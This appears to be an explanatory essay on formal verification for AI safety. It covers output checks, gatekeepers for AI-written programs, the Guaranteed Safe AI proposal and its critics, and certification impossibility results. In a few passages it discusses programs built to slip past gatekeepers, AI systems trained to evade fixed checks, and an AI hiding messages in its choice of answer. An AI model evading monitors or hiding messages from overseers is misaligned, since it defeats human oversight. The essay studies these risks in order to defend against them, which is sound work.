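Developers can extend mechanical checking by looking for conditions that every good artifact must meet. A program can reject artifacts that fail such a condition, but somebody still has to judge those that pass. For example, a program could read the medicine, dose and frequency in a reply and reject it if it advises a healthy adult to take more than 1 gram of paracetamol at once or 4 grams in a day. This check would catch the 10-gram overdose that the warfarin rubric missed.

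Suppose 10 of 100 replies contain a serious error, and a set of such checks catches six of them without rejecting any good replies. Four of the remaining 94 are bad, so the error rate falls from 10% to 4.3%. Those four errors may be subtler than the six that were caught, so it is a mistake for reviewers to read a reply less carefully because it has passed.

The method also works where people disagree about values. A policy that gave Maria 38,000 dollars and Tom 48,000 would leave both worse off than policy B, which gives them 40,000 and 50,000. B scores higher on the sum, the product and the minimum, so a computer can discard the new policy before anyone argues about fairness. The computer can't choose between B and C, because Tom does better under B and Maria does better under C.

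A condition that seems necessary may have exceptions. A dying patient who has taken morphine for months may need a dose that would kill someone else, so a check with a fixed morphine limit would block good care. Physicians would have to write the exceptions into the check or be able to override it.

A dose is easy to check because it is stated in the text. A rule about what a program will do in future is much harder to check. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a gatekeeper who reads an AI-written program and must decide whether to let it run, given that it must never perform a particular forbidden action. Watching the program run can reveal a violation, but a thousand steps without one do not prove that the next step will be safe.

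Pérez-Acle proves that if programs may run without limit, no set of rules backed by checkable evidence can approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones. One program in the paper searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true.

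A gatekeeper can avoid this by accepting only programs whose text does not contain the forbidden operation. This check is sound, but it rejects many harmless programs. In complete sets of very small model programs, it accepted 71.9% of the safe ones with three states and 47.3% of those with five. A gatekeeper can also stop the operation while the program runs, or set a time limit. Alternatively, the rule can require something a finite record can confirm, such as asking for approval before the first change to a file.

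The problem is rare in random programs. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million of them. 1.6% were unsafe, and a 128-step test caught every violation. But when he generated programs to defeat particular gatekeepers, they got past every gatekeeper that did less work than running the program for the whole time limit. An AI system trained to get past a fixed gatekeeper may resemble those programs more than the random ones.

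### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious proposal would extend formal verification to what happens in the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of systems with three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. In the earlier notation, the checker gains an input:

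V(specification, world model, artifact) = accept or reject

Lean can check a proof without a world model, but checking whether a piece of advice causes harm requires one, because the harm depends on what the reader does with the advice. The designers can allow for uncertainty by using many world models. The verifier might then have to show that the probability of harm stays below some limit ε in every model.

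Dalrymple and colleagues think that testing can't provide enough assurance for very capable systems. An autonomous car that drives a million miles safely gives some evidence about its accident rate, but other drivers may start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them. The authors compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later helped cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

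"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks safety specifications from level 0, which has none, to level 7, which covers everything people might want in every context. Level 2 includes rules written in ordinary language and interpreted by an opaque AI system. Barnett's function, where someone asks a language model whether an outcome is good, would fall roughly there. Level 3 consists of handwritten formal rules for limited properties, such as whether a robot avoids collisions.

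Their example of a hard specification is that a chatbot should never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the user's life, and people disagree about borderline cases. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but checking this would need a reliable way to read its beliefs.

World models introduce their own errors. In a simple case from the paper, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, so a guarantee over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 100 steps, this lower bound is 37% if ε is 1% and 90% if ε is 0.1%. Yu (2026) adds in *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate predictions alone don't make such a system safe, because mistakes can also enter through its observations, memory or evaluation of plans. *Foundation World Models for Agents that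 Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that verifiers can analyse, and cites methods that measure how much a simplified model differs from the original.

### Dickson's objections and Ammann's answers

The most detailed criticism is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dickson mainly objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021, but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would still leave a failure rate of about 40%.

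Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model and that nobody could collect the data such models need. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell was near the limit of the science, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. To prove that a chatbot's reply will not misinform anyone, a designer would have to know who might read it, and even a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context. Dickson doubts that AI will solve these modelling problems before it becomes dangerous. Finally, a proof about a machine's design doesn't show that a particular machine was built to that design.

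Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, answers these points in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be correct without giving the temperature at any moment, and this upper limit may be all the safety proof requires. Ammann calls this a *sound overapproximation*, a model that allows for everything that could happen and perhaps some things that couldn't. It requires much less data about the starting conditions than an exact model does. Cryptographic authentication and trusted hardware could tie a proof to a particular system.

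The parties also disagree about what the proposal promises. Dickson describes its supporters as expecting failure rates of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe replies that a specification can allow some probability of harm, and Ammann says that the verifier may prove only an upper limit on that probability. A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that Dickson sometimes attacks a stronger claim than anyone made. For example, one proposal was for machines that provably can't make certain known pathogens, which doesn't require simulating the whole human body.

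Ammann suggests testing whether any protein in a virus could help it enter human cells, and rejecting the virus if one might. This would also rule out some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts. But the test is a sound approximation only if biologists understand every relevant way in which proteins and cells interact. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proposals of this kind need biology far beyond the current state of the art.

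Engineers can add a *runtime monitor*, which compares what happens with what the world model predicted and switches to a simpler, trusted controller if the two differ. That works for a power grid, where a backup can restore a safe state. It would be much less useful for family advice, since there is no comparable backup that can reconcile two brothers who have stopped speaking.

Ammann concedes most of the point about chatbots, writing that formally specifying safety "seems intractable in this context" because natural language is so open. The approach suits power grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well. Yet Ammann also presents it as a way to contain AI systems that could exploit human psychology. A commenter on Ammann's response asks how anyone could build a sound overapproximation of psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it.

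The original paper suggests allowing for a set of possible human reactions and requiring advice to be safe under all of them. If the set includes every reaction, almost any sentence could lead to harm. For example, somebody told to "call your brother" might drive to his house in a rage. The verifier would then reject nearly all advice. To avoid this, the designers would have to exclude some reactions, and they would need a trustworthy theory of psychology to know which ones.

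Verification could still limit how much an AI influences the people who use its work. If the verifier proves that a solution is correct and that no other solution exists, the AI can only supply that solution or decline, so it can't hide a message in its choice of answer. A scheduling problem can sometimes be narrowed to one answer in this way, but a letter of advice can't, because many different letters would be equally good.

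### A proof that full certification is impossible

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no procedure for certifying AI systems can have all of these properties:

- *soundness*: it never certifies a misaligned system
- *completeness*: it certifies every aligned system
- *tractability*: it finishes in a reasonable time, even for large systems

Any two of these properties are possible together. For example, a procedure that certifies every system is fast and never rejects an aligned one, but it is useless because it is unsound.

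The proof assumes that the systems can compute a very wide range of functions, which makes exact verification extremely slow in the worst case. For systems that can carry out any computation, exact verification is impossible even with unlimited time. Agarwal notes that today's language models don't strictly belong to that class, because they have limited memory and precision. The proof also assumes that alignment concerns all possible inputs, so good behaviour on any finite set of them can't prove that a system is aligned.

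A toy system illustrates the second assumption. It takes a number between 0 and 1 and answers 1 if the number is above a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it answers 1 on at least 95% of the range, so θ must be at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their answers differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A tester who never tries an input in that gap can't tell them apart.

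This example applies only to testers who see just the outputs. Anyone who could read the system's code would see the threshold at once. In Agarwal's own experiment, a verifier that read a small network's weights certified continuous regions, each containing infinitely many inputs, covering up to 49% of the target area. The second half of the proof is therefore less general than stated, though exact verification is still hard in the worst case.

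Even if the whole theorem holds, it is only a limited objection to guaranteed safe AI, whose supporters already give up completeness. Ammann's virus test would reject some harmless sequences, and a grid controller might refuse some good plans. Agarwal agrees that sound and fast verification is possible on a limited range of inputs, and asks developers to state that range. The theorem also concerns certifying an entire AI system in advance. Lean avoids this problem by checking one proof at a time, regardless of what system wrote it.

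Value-laden criteria face an earlier obstacle, because Agarwal's framework starts with a mathematical definition of alignment that somebody has already supplied. Daniel's case has no such definition that both a hedonist and an objective-list theorist would accept, and a faster verifier would not help them find one.

The largest effort to build guaranteed safe AI has moved towards problems with clearer specifications. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the programme, Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that general-purpose models improved so fast that training specialised ones no longer made sense. The programme would instead work on tools for mathematical modelling and proof, with a formally verified firewall as a possible first demonstration.

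Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's current plan, that by May 2026 an early international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind such verifiers had become less likely. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity. Ammann expects that as machines do more of the proving, trust "concentrates into the specs" and the assumptions around them, which people will have to read very carefully. ARIA is therefore also funding research on how groups with different preferences can agree on acceptable risks.
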